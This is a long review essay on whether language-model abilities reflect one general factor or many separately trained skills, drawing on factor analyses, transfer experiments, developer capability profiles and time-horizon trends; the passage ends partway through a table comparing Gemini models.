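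The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who promote a different way of testing AI, argues that factor analysis is less suitable for AI than for people. The structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists have spent decades assembling varied tests, whereas AI models change every few months and the available benchmarks favour certain subjects. The team attributes the disagreement between researchers who find one factor and those who find two or three mainly to these two problems.

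A general factor doesn't show how uniform any one model's abilities are, so they go too far when they add that having only one to three underlying capabilities would be inconsistent with jaggedness.

**Saturation.** As a benchmark becomes too easy, its correlations with other benchmarks weaken. Suppose random noise in its scores has a standard deviation of about one point, and its true correlation with another, perfectly measured benchmark is 0.80. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the measured correlation is still 0.80. If most models are close to the maximum and their true scores have a standard deviation of only one point, half of the variance in measured scores is noise, and the measured correlation falls to 0.57. A set of old, easy tests could therefore make a general factor look weaker among strong models.

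Filling in missing scores can raise or lower the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.70, and half of the models have no score on one of them. If an analyst predicts each missing score from the other benchmark, the filled-in points all fall on a line, and the correlation rises to 0.81. With three-quarters of the scores missing, it rises to 0.89. If half are missing and the analyst fills them in with the benchmark's average instead, the correlation drops to about 0.5.

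Good methods for estimating missing scores reduce the error but don't eliminate it. When two models' true scores differed by at least two points, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's estimates ranked them correctly 88% of the time. Estimated scores cannot explain the highest published shares, because Ilić, Krakauer and Zhu all used models with no missing scores. The Epoch AI analysis that did fill in missing scores found one of the lowest shares, about half.

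### Rating what each question demands

The ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels") does not use correlations between models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales before testing any model. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how much work a question involves (volume) and how unusual it is (atypicality). Atypicality helps to detect contamination, because a model may have memorized the answer to a common question.

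Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with written descriptions and examples of the levels. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. This question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings. They then tested 15 language models and plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of demand on each scale. These curves give each model a profile of 18 ability scores. In a simplified case with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

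A prediction program based on the ratings worked fairly well on tasks it had not seen. Its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across the 15 models and was highest for GPT-4o.

The ratings also suggest that benchmarks with different names correlate partly because they require some of the same abilities. The ADeLe Team listed the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks claims to measure and, based on what its questions demand, the abilities it does measure. They then calculated what share of all the abilities listed for each benchmark were on both lists. The highest share was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems. MMLU-Pro and MATH both had 17%, and nine benchmarks had 0%. Zhou and colleagues also found that many benchmarks require abilities they don't claim to measure. If a mathematics test and a law test both depend on careful reading, their scores will rise together even if mathematical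 and legal ability are unrelated.

An ADeLe profile does not change when other models join the sample. The ADeLe team contrasts this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks in the data. But the team chose to use 18 scales rather than deriving that number from data, and it says the initial choice of scales matters less than how well they predict results.

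The method also does not show how strongly the 18 abilities rise together across models. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason at length raised scores for logic, mathematics and understanding other people. Models that differ only in size would therefore differ mostly in knowledge, and models that differ in reasoning training would differ mostly in reasoning. A general factor calculated from ADeLe profiles would still depend on which models were in the sample.

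## Do scores rise together because of one ability or many trained at once?

Epoch AI describes two ways a general factor could arise. Under the *deep* explanation, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. Under the *contingent* explanation, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all these abilities at once.

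Both explanations have precedents. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text began to beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

If the deep explanation is right, progress in coding and maths should carry over to fields where training is difficult. If the contingent explanation is right, developers will have to pay for each improvement separately, and broad progress will continue only while they keep funding it.

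### Why correlations cannot settle the question

Unrelated skills can correlate strongly just because they all improve with time, as in the earlier example of coding and chess. Spreading a training budget evenly over many separate abilities would have the same effect. The correlations, loadings and eigenvalues could then be identical to those from a single general ability. A larger score matrix would make the estimates more precise but would not distinguish the two explanations.

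Transfer, the effect of training in one field on performance in another, could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a developer spends extra money on maths alone. Scores in coding and law should also rise if the spending raises general ability, but only maths should improve if the abilities are separate. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent explanation in its "Claudiness" component, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Training experiments are a more direct test.

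### Three explanations from human testing

Spearman believed that all intellectual tasks draw on a common "mental energy". According to Krakauer, later researchers identified the common cause with fast processing, efficient neurons or a network linking the parietal and frontal regions of the brain. This is the deep explanation applied to people. Krakauer suggests that the equivalent in language models could be their architecture or their training objective, predicting text. But nearly all the models share both, so they can't explain differences in scores. A better candidate would be something that varies, such as how much a model learned in its first stage of training.

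In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. If the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 700 of them at random, two tests will share about 490, and their scores will correlate at about 490 / 700 = 0.7. If one test uses a proportion p of the abilities and another uses a proportion q, the expected correlation is √p × √q. This is a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's theory, so a general factor appears even though the small abilities are unrelated. In a language model, these small abilities might include keeping track of quantities or checking an answer before giving it. Training on one task should then help with another to the extent that they share these abilities.

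Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006: abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more science, and knowing some science makes harder books easier to read. In their mathematical model, each ability settles at

level = own limit + M × (sum of the other abilities' levels)

where M is the strength of the help. With two abilities and M = 0.5, levels correlate at 0.8 even if the limits are unrelated. Something similar may happen in AI training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes reinforcement learning on visual tasks that also raised scores on two text exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Text-only examples had also prepared the model for visual tasks better than hand-made visual examples did.

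In all three theories, the correlations come from how the mind works or develops, whereas under the contingent explanation they come from developers' decisions. The closest human equivalent would be a school system that taught some children more of every subject than it taught others.

### Does training in one subject help with others?

Most transfer experiments use one of two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely, usually those with a correct final answer.

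In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well at maths had not gained much in other fields, though the ones trained with reinforcement learning transferred more. They then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with fine-tuning on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B.

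| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition maths | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

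After reinforcement learning, all six scores were higher, as the deep explanation predicts. But the gains ranged from 27 points in maths to less than 1 in following instructions, with 15 in science and 11 in programming. Such uneven gains fit Thomson's overlapping abilities better than a single ability, although points on different benchmarks are not strictly comparable. The printed average for reinforcement learning on reasoning outside maths is 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0, so the paper's averages need checking.

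In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B, with reinforcement learning on the same maths problems. Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside maths and got worse on 6. Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10. Their scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, Qwen gained 4.9 points and Gemma lost 2.2, while on a test of using software tools Qwen lost 8.2 and Gemma gained 9.3.

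These results count against a strong version of the deep explanation, in which improving at maths would always improve every other ability. Gemma is a weak test, though, because its MATH500 score rose by only 2 points, from 80.9 to 82.9, so there was little improvement to transfer.

The new experiment also casts doubt on one of the largest gains reported in the earlier experiment. Huan and colleagues reported a rise from 10.7 to 65.4 on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about plans. Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the same base model at 54.3 before training and 66.1 after. Most of the original 55-point gain therefore probably came from how the base model responded to the test, such as by failing to answer in the required format.

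How much training in one field raises scores in another depends on both the field trained and the field tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six fields at a time: maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. Scores in maths, programming and science improved readily even when the training came from another field, while scores in the other three improved substantially only with training in the same field.

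The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, when the model learns from text that contains a lot of maths, code and science. Later training in almost any field can then bring out what the model already knows about these subjects. Logic puzzles and tables are less common in that text, so the model has to learn more about them from scratch. Training in other fields also helped less on harder tests within the same field. It raised scores on short programming exercises more than on LiveCodeBench.

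Even the difficulty of the training problems affected transfer. Training the smaller model on harder maths problems instead of a mixture raised its score on the AIME maths competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on the HumanEval programming problems from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### New ability, or better use of an old one?

When training improves a model's scores in a field it wasn't trained on, the training may have built a general ability, or it may have helped the model use abilities it already had. Several results support the second explanation, at least for small models.

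*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 maths problems with a reward for correct answers. It trained a second copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a reward from another model that predicts which responses people will like and is never given a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Before | Maths training | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
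| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Yin and colleagues found that chat training improved maths almost as much as maths training did. Better formatting can't explain the gain, because errors of reasoning on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training, and before it only 1.8% of responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. They also found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains on tasks with checkable answers. Since such different kinds of training have such similar effects after so few examples, they are probably bringing out an ability from pretraining.

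Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Maths training improved performance on open-ended requests less than half as much as chat training did. The chat requests covered many subjects, so the comparison is partly between narrow and broad training.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem also shows what it could do before training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues let Qwen try each problem 1,024 times. On the 2024 AIME, maths training doubled its chance of solving a problem on a given attempt, from 16% to 33%. But the model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once before the training and 25 after it. On the 2025 contest, the count rose from 23 to 25. Training made the model succeed far more often, but the number of problems it solved at least once changed little. The exception was BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded and training raised the share of problems solved at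 least once from 34% to 51%.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. A model first picks a strategy, such as algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out. In their simplified mathematical version with one training problem, the model's chance of choosing a strategy on a new problem is proportional to

old chance on the new problem × (new chance / old chance on the training problem)^c

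where c measures how similar the model finds the two problems. Suppose that a model tries every case 30% of the time and uses algebra 70% of the time, and that training on one problem changes this to 90% and 10%. On a new problem with c = 0.5 and the same starting preferences, the chance of trying every case rises from 30% to 66%. If that strategy works on the new problem, performance improves. If only algebra works, the chance of choosing a valid strategy drops from 70% to 34%.

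The same mechanism can therefore produce both transfer and forgetting. As in Thomson's theory, tasks are linked by what they have in common, but here training on one task can also harm another. As the theory would suggest, Qwen used fewer strategies after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 across 240 questions with 16 answers each.

### Transfer between similar tasks

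Transfer is more reliable between similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, a much larger model than those in the experiments above, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. The model improved on all six outside coding benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One of them, SWE-Marathon, has tasks that take hours, far longer than any in the training, and the model solved 5 of its 20 tasks, up from 1. The researchers compared the model's work before and after training and found that the new behaviours were ones the training tasks had rewarded.

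Changing the software around a model can remove such gains. *CoTrace* (2026) describes how an agent was trained to work in a computer terminal through a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. On the test used during development, fine-tuning added 10 solved tasks and reinforcement learning added 12. The researchers then tested the models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a different harness. The base model solved 18.7 on average, the fine-tuned model solved 18.3, and reinforcement learning added only about one task. Reinforcement learning did help on a separate test of repairing software, with either harness.

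Social tasks show a similar pattern. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model in six kinds of social interaction, two of which involve haggling over prices. Training on the first kind of haggling raised the score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. But training on arranging calendars made the model worse at both haggling and job interviews.

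### When fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ

Reinforcement learning usually does less damage than fine-tuning outside the training field, most likely because the model learns from its own answers and doesn't need to adopt another model's style. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's next-word probabilities less than fine-tuning did. The shift in the model's internal activity, which they also measured, is a less convincing explanation. On maths questions the shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after fine-tuning, but on tasks that require little reasoning, where the fine-tuned model lost the most, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2.

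Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on maths solutions lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks outside maths and Qwen's on 10 of them. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably closer to Qwen's own writing than to Gemma's. Yet Qwen scored 56.1 on GPQA Diamond after fine-tuning, compared with 47.3 after reinforcement learning, and it also scored much higher on the AIME after fine-tuning.

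Some of the apparent forgetting may not be a loss of knowledge. Both fine-tuned models scored exactly 0 on HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgments. Guessing would score much higher, so the models probably failed to give usable answers.

Later work suggests that fine-tuning can transfer well under the right conditions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of fine-tuning's poor record to training on instructions that are always worded the same way. With varied instructions and step-by-step solutions, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance in other fields first fell and then recovered as training continued, so a short experiment can miss the eventual gain. Good example solutions and a stronger base model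 also helped, but safety got worse as reasoning improved. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than the method itself.

When fine-tuning a model on one task doesn't improve its scores on others, that is poor evidence that scores rise together because many abilities are trained at once. The model may have gained a general ability but stopped answering in the expected way.

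### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also measure transfer by removing a subject from training and seeing how much of the ability remains. Moonshot did this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone would be able to download the model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

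| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without it | 81.0% |

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model becoming steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the general coding tasks. In the test, a model gets a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has up to three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

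The version with the material gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the version without it gained 47.7, or 83% as much (73% in log-odds). Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the removed material, but removing it doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%.

This is good evidence of transfer from general coding to hacking, but the two skills are closely related. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, testing ideas and persisting through failures, and ordinary software work provides practice in all three. We can't tell from this result whether coding practice would help with medicine or law.

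The removal was also incomplete. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so the released model inherited some hacking skill. General coding data may also contain plenty about bugs and how to find them. The comparison therefore measures the effect of *additional* security training, and a model that had never learned about security might do much worse.

Kimi K3's results are a reason not to expect too much transfer between skills. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But British and American government institutes found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

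### Testing models on something unusual

Epoch AI proposes another way to separate the explanations, by testing models on a task that is unusual for them and absent from their training data, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. They should if the deep explanation is right, but the contingent explanation gives no reason to expect this, because no developer has worked on the task.

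Outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them. If so, a search among well-known unusual tasks would turn up too many that seem unrelated to general capability. A positive result would not rule out Thomson's theory, since even an unusual task may require familiar skills such as careful reading.

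EBR-bench is one candidate for Epoch AI's test, but it is unsuitable at present. It measures whether models learn from their mistakes as they repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. When Epoch launched it in July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence that any model learned from experience. If no model improves with practice, there are no differences in improvement to correlate with general capability, so the result is compatible with both explanations. Models' scores on their first game could still follow the general factor, but those scores don't measure learning.

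Artificial Analysis's humanoid-control test, from November 2026, may be more useful, since most language models have presumably had little practice at moving a body. A fair comparison would need to include many models of similar age and account for which developers train their models for robotics.

Logic puzzles provide a small-scale version of the test. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter models that started from the same base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL were trained mainly on maths, while Guru-7B was trained on all six fields, including zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who has which house, pet or drink.

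| Model | MATH500 | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 87.0 | 0.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| Guru-7B | 77.3 | 39.4 |

The two models that were better at maths scored close to zero on the puzzles, even though the test gives partial credit and random guesses should earn some points. This suggests that they were not giving their answers in the required form. Part of what Guru-7B learned may have been how to fill in the grid, so the result is weaker evidence for separate abilities than the scores alone would suggest.

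The visual pattern puzzles mentioned earlier also point towards separate abilities, but too few models took them for the result to be conclusive.

### What developers' spending reveals

AI developers spend heavily on training environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks from a particular industry and receives a reward for doing them well. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent explanation than Claudiness is. If practice in coding made models equally good at accounting, developers would have little reason to pay experts to build accounting tasks.

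The argument shows that transfer is incomplete, but not that it is small. Suppose that $10 million of legal tasks would raise a model's score on legal work by 5 points, while $10 million of extra coding tasks would raise it by 3. A developer that wanted to sell to law firms would buy the legal tasks, even though the coding tasks would provide more than half of the benefit. When several companies compete for the same customers, even a small lead can justify the cost.

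Developers might also buy varied tasks to raise a general ability. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six fields usually worked as well as training on the target field alone, and sometimes better. Moonshot reports on the Kimi blog that it trained K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" and saw consistent gains in every one. Because the model trained in all of them, the gains could have come from learning each domain separately, from one ability that benefited from variety, or from both. To find out, Moonshot would have to leave out other domains one at a time, as it did with hacking, including some that have much less in common with the rest than hacking does.

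## Are capability profiles pulling apart as developers specialise?

A capability profile is a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses once its overall level is set aside. Different developers' profiles could become less alike, so that a buyer would go to one company for code and another for maths. Each model could also become more uneven by human standards, even if developers' profiles stayed alike. For example, if no developer taught its models to read clock faces, they would all share that weakness. AI scores alone can show differences between developers, but measuring unevenness by human standards also requires human scores. There is little good evidence so far that developers' models are becoming less alike. Models are still very uneven compared with people, though some of the widest gaps have narrowed.

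### Did the general factor weaken after 2024?

If developers specialised, the model that led in one field would less often lead in the others, and the general factor would account for less of the variance. Krakauer reports such a fall. Most of his table is empty, but 22 of the 39 models have scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. He divided these 22 into four periods and analysed each separately:

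| Period | Typical development | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Early scaling | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large general models | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | Competition between many laboratories | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | Reasoning models | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

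Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories first took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise in reasoning, tools and code.

The last period has only four models, so its 64% means very little. Four models with random scores on four unrelated tests would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so few points nearly always line up in some direction. Krakauer agrees that the sample is too small to test for a second factor. He found none in the seven larger samples he could test.

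Range restriction could also have caused the fall without any specialisation, because correlations drop when the models in a sample are closer in overall ability. A correlation of 0.90 means that general ability has nine times the variance of whatever is specific to each test. If the specific variance stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.43 when the standard deviation of general ability shrinks to less than a third of its earlier value. Krakauer's scores make a narrowing of that size plausible. On his scale from 0 to 100, models from the second period range from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat to at least 58 for GPT-4, while o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, both from the last period, score 100.

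This effect will probably get stronger, because leading models are converging in overall level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the top four developers within 25 points of one another on Chatbot Arena. A year earlier, the top four models were about 97 points apart. Correlations within such a close group would be weak even if every developer trained its models the same way.

Krakauer's better comparison adds GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark. The first component's share of the variance falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He interprets the drop as real divergence because models released within a few months of each other share almost no time trend. But the second period lasted about a year and the third only six months, so the later models may well be closer in ability, which would lower the share even without specialisation. The samples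 are also small. If all five tests were equally correlated, shares of 92% and 77% would correspond to correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. For any one pair of tests, a difference of that size between two groups of seven is well within chance.

He found the same 77% after subtracting the time trend from the scores of all 19 models that had five, and he takes it to describe the current state of the field. But those models come from several periods, so the figure describes all of them together rather than the newest ones specifically.

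When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the four-test share hardly moved. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This method errs in the other direction, because the weak early models stay in the sample and keep the correlations high.

He also looked for specialisation by removing the first component, the general factor, from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. As in the earlier example of coding and maths, removing a component itself produces negative correlations, and almost any five tests would average about −0.25.

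MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer describes the first pair as reasoning and the second as execution, but the first pair is also harder. Strong models can still outscore others on hard tests when their scores on easy ones are near the maximum, and that alone could produce the two pairs.

The first component rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample, which he considers the most consequential change. The old and new weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.994, so both would rank models in nearly the same order.

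### Coding and science scores by laboratory

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared laboratories directly. The data are 34 models from ten laboratories, released between June 2024 and March 2026, with scores on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and GPQA Diamond (graduate science). The two scores correlate at 0.72, so each accounts for about half of the variance in the other. The line that best predicts science from coding is

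expected GPQA Diamond score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified score

A model's distance from this line is a simple measure of its profile. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on coding, so its expected science score is about 88. Its actual science score was 91.3, slightly above the line. On average, Google's main models are 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's are 6.9 below it.

Amin also fitted a separate line for each laboratory, and the slopes differed fivefold. Each extra point in coding went with 1.15 extra points in science at Google and 0.23 at DeepSeek. Neither figure is reliable, and Google's drops to 0.57 when one weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is removed.

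DeepSeek's slope comes partly from wrong data. Amin lists GPQA Diamond scores of 66.2 for DeepSeek-V2.5 and 75.9 for DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's technical report on V3, those are the models' MMLU-Pro scores, and their GPQA Diamond scores are 41.3 and 59.1. With the correct scores, DeepSeek's slope is 0.67.

The correction also removes what Amin calls DeepSeek's reversal from science to coding. It moves V2.5 from 11 points above the line to about 14 below it, so DeepSeek did not start out stronger in science. Amin attributes the reversal to pretraining and calls such shifts permanent, but even on Amin's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is back above the line.

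Amin also finds variation among Anthropic's models, from 13.1 points below the line for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 3.5 above it for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic sells Sonnet and Opus side by side, so the difference between them is not a change of direction over time. Test settings can also change a model's score considerably. GPT-5.4 scored 84.2 on GPQA Diamond at its standard reasoning effort and 92.0 at its highest, a gain of 7.8 points without retraining.

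Newer models are closer to the line than older ones, whereas they should be further from it if profiles were pulling apart. In Amin's table, the typical (root-mean-square) distance is about 11 points for the 15 models that scored below 70 on coding, most of them older, and about 6 points for the other 19. Five models from April 2026, which Amin did not use to fit the line, are all within 3 points of it. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since models that score above 90 on a test have little room to differ. These scores are therefore evidence against divergence between laboratories, but they don't prove convergence.

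### Separate indices for software, maths and hacking

Epoch AI calculates separate capability scores for software engineering and maths, each from at least two benchmarks in the field, though two is a thin basis for a profile. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using scores from the chosen field. The results are on the general scale, so a model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

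Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in most generations, including recent ones, Claude models score higher in software engineering than in general. They score lower in maths, but the gap has shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which is within the usual margin of error. The software lead fits the "Claudiness" component, while the smaller maths gap suggests that the maths weakness is fading. Developers' models still differed in September 2026, when Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led on maths but not on software engineering.

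These indices compare models only with one another. If every other developer caught up in coding, Claude's software lead would disappear without any change in Claude. The general score also includes the software and maths benchmarks, so strength in those fields raises it, and the gap between a model's score in either field and its general score looks smaller than it would if the general score used only unrelated benchmarks.

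The indices also cannot show that one field is improving faster than another, because fitting the general index to benchmark scores turns faster progress into a steeper slope. Suppose that over a year typical models rise from 140 to 150 on the general index, from 27% to 73% on a maths benchmark and from 38% to 62% on a law benchmark. Maths scores have risen about twice as much as law scores. The fit gives both benchmarks a difficulty of 145, but it gives maths a slope of 0.2 and law a slope of 0.1. Converting the scores back with those slopes puts the models at 140 and then 150 in both fields.

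Sudden jumps in one field can still show up, and a developer's models can still go from weak to strong in a field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds such a jump in hacking. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

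This is good evidence of a large jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but it does not yet show that the model's capability profile is more lopsided. To show that, Epoch would have to find that general capability rose less than hacking ability, and it compared the model only with the earlier trend in hacking. The advance may also have been limited to some hacking skills, since Epoch found much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

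### Do some fields improve faster than others?

Comparing growth between fields requires a common unit, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If success falls with task length at METR's usual rate, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

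METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this measure to nine benchmarks:

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

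Fields with equal doubling times are pulling apart if you measure the gap in minutes, but not if you measure it in doublings. If a model's time horizon is 100 minutes in coding and 2 minutes in operating a desktop, and both double every four months, they reach 800 and 16 minutes after a year. The gap grows from 98 minutes to 784, but the ratio is still 50. METR counts in doublings, and on that scale computer use was following the same path as coding, about two years behind.

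Driving diverges from the other domains by either measure. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every three months grows about a hundredfold, while Tesla's doubles. But Tesla's software is separate from the chatbots and coding agents in the other rows, so its slow progress is not evidence about any one model's capability profile.

METR's figures are rough. For several benchmarks it had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When it made the same assumption for LiveCodeBench, where it knew the true slope, it overestimated the rate of growth. The measure doesn't work in some fields. For example, METR could not estimate a horizon for questions about videos, because models did only slightly worse with long videos than with short ones.

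The choice of fields probably matters more. Benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can easily train models on them. METR notes that its benchmarks leave out most of the skills needed in nursing and management, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Fields where AI progress is slow are therefore likely to be missing from the comparison.

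Newer estimates of how fast AI is improving at hacking are close to those for software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software over the same period, based on METR's data. Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder. Three months before its February estimate, AISI had put the doubling time for hacking at 8 months, so its revision was much larger than the gap between hacking and software. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten AISI's trend, and AISI can't yet tell whether they mark a new, faster one.

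The strongest models are also becoming harder to compare. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take 8 hours or more. If the strongest models are now improving at different speeds in software and hacking, neither set of tasks could measure the difference well.

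### How uneven are models by human standards?

Time horizons use people to measure how long tasks are, but not how much people differ in skill. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure that does. For each task they calculate

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

and limit the result to between −3 and 3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z values across tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task gets 0, as does one that trails them by the same margin.

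The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, illustrate the index with two Gemini models and two tests, the AIME 2025 maths competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles:

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
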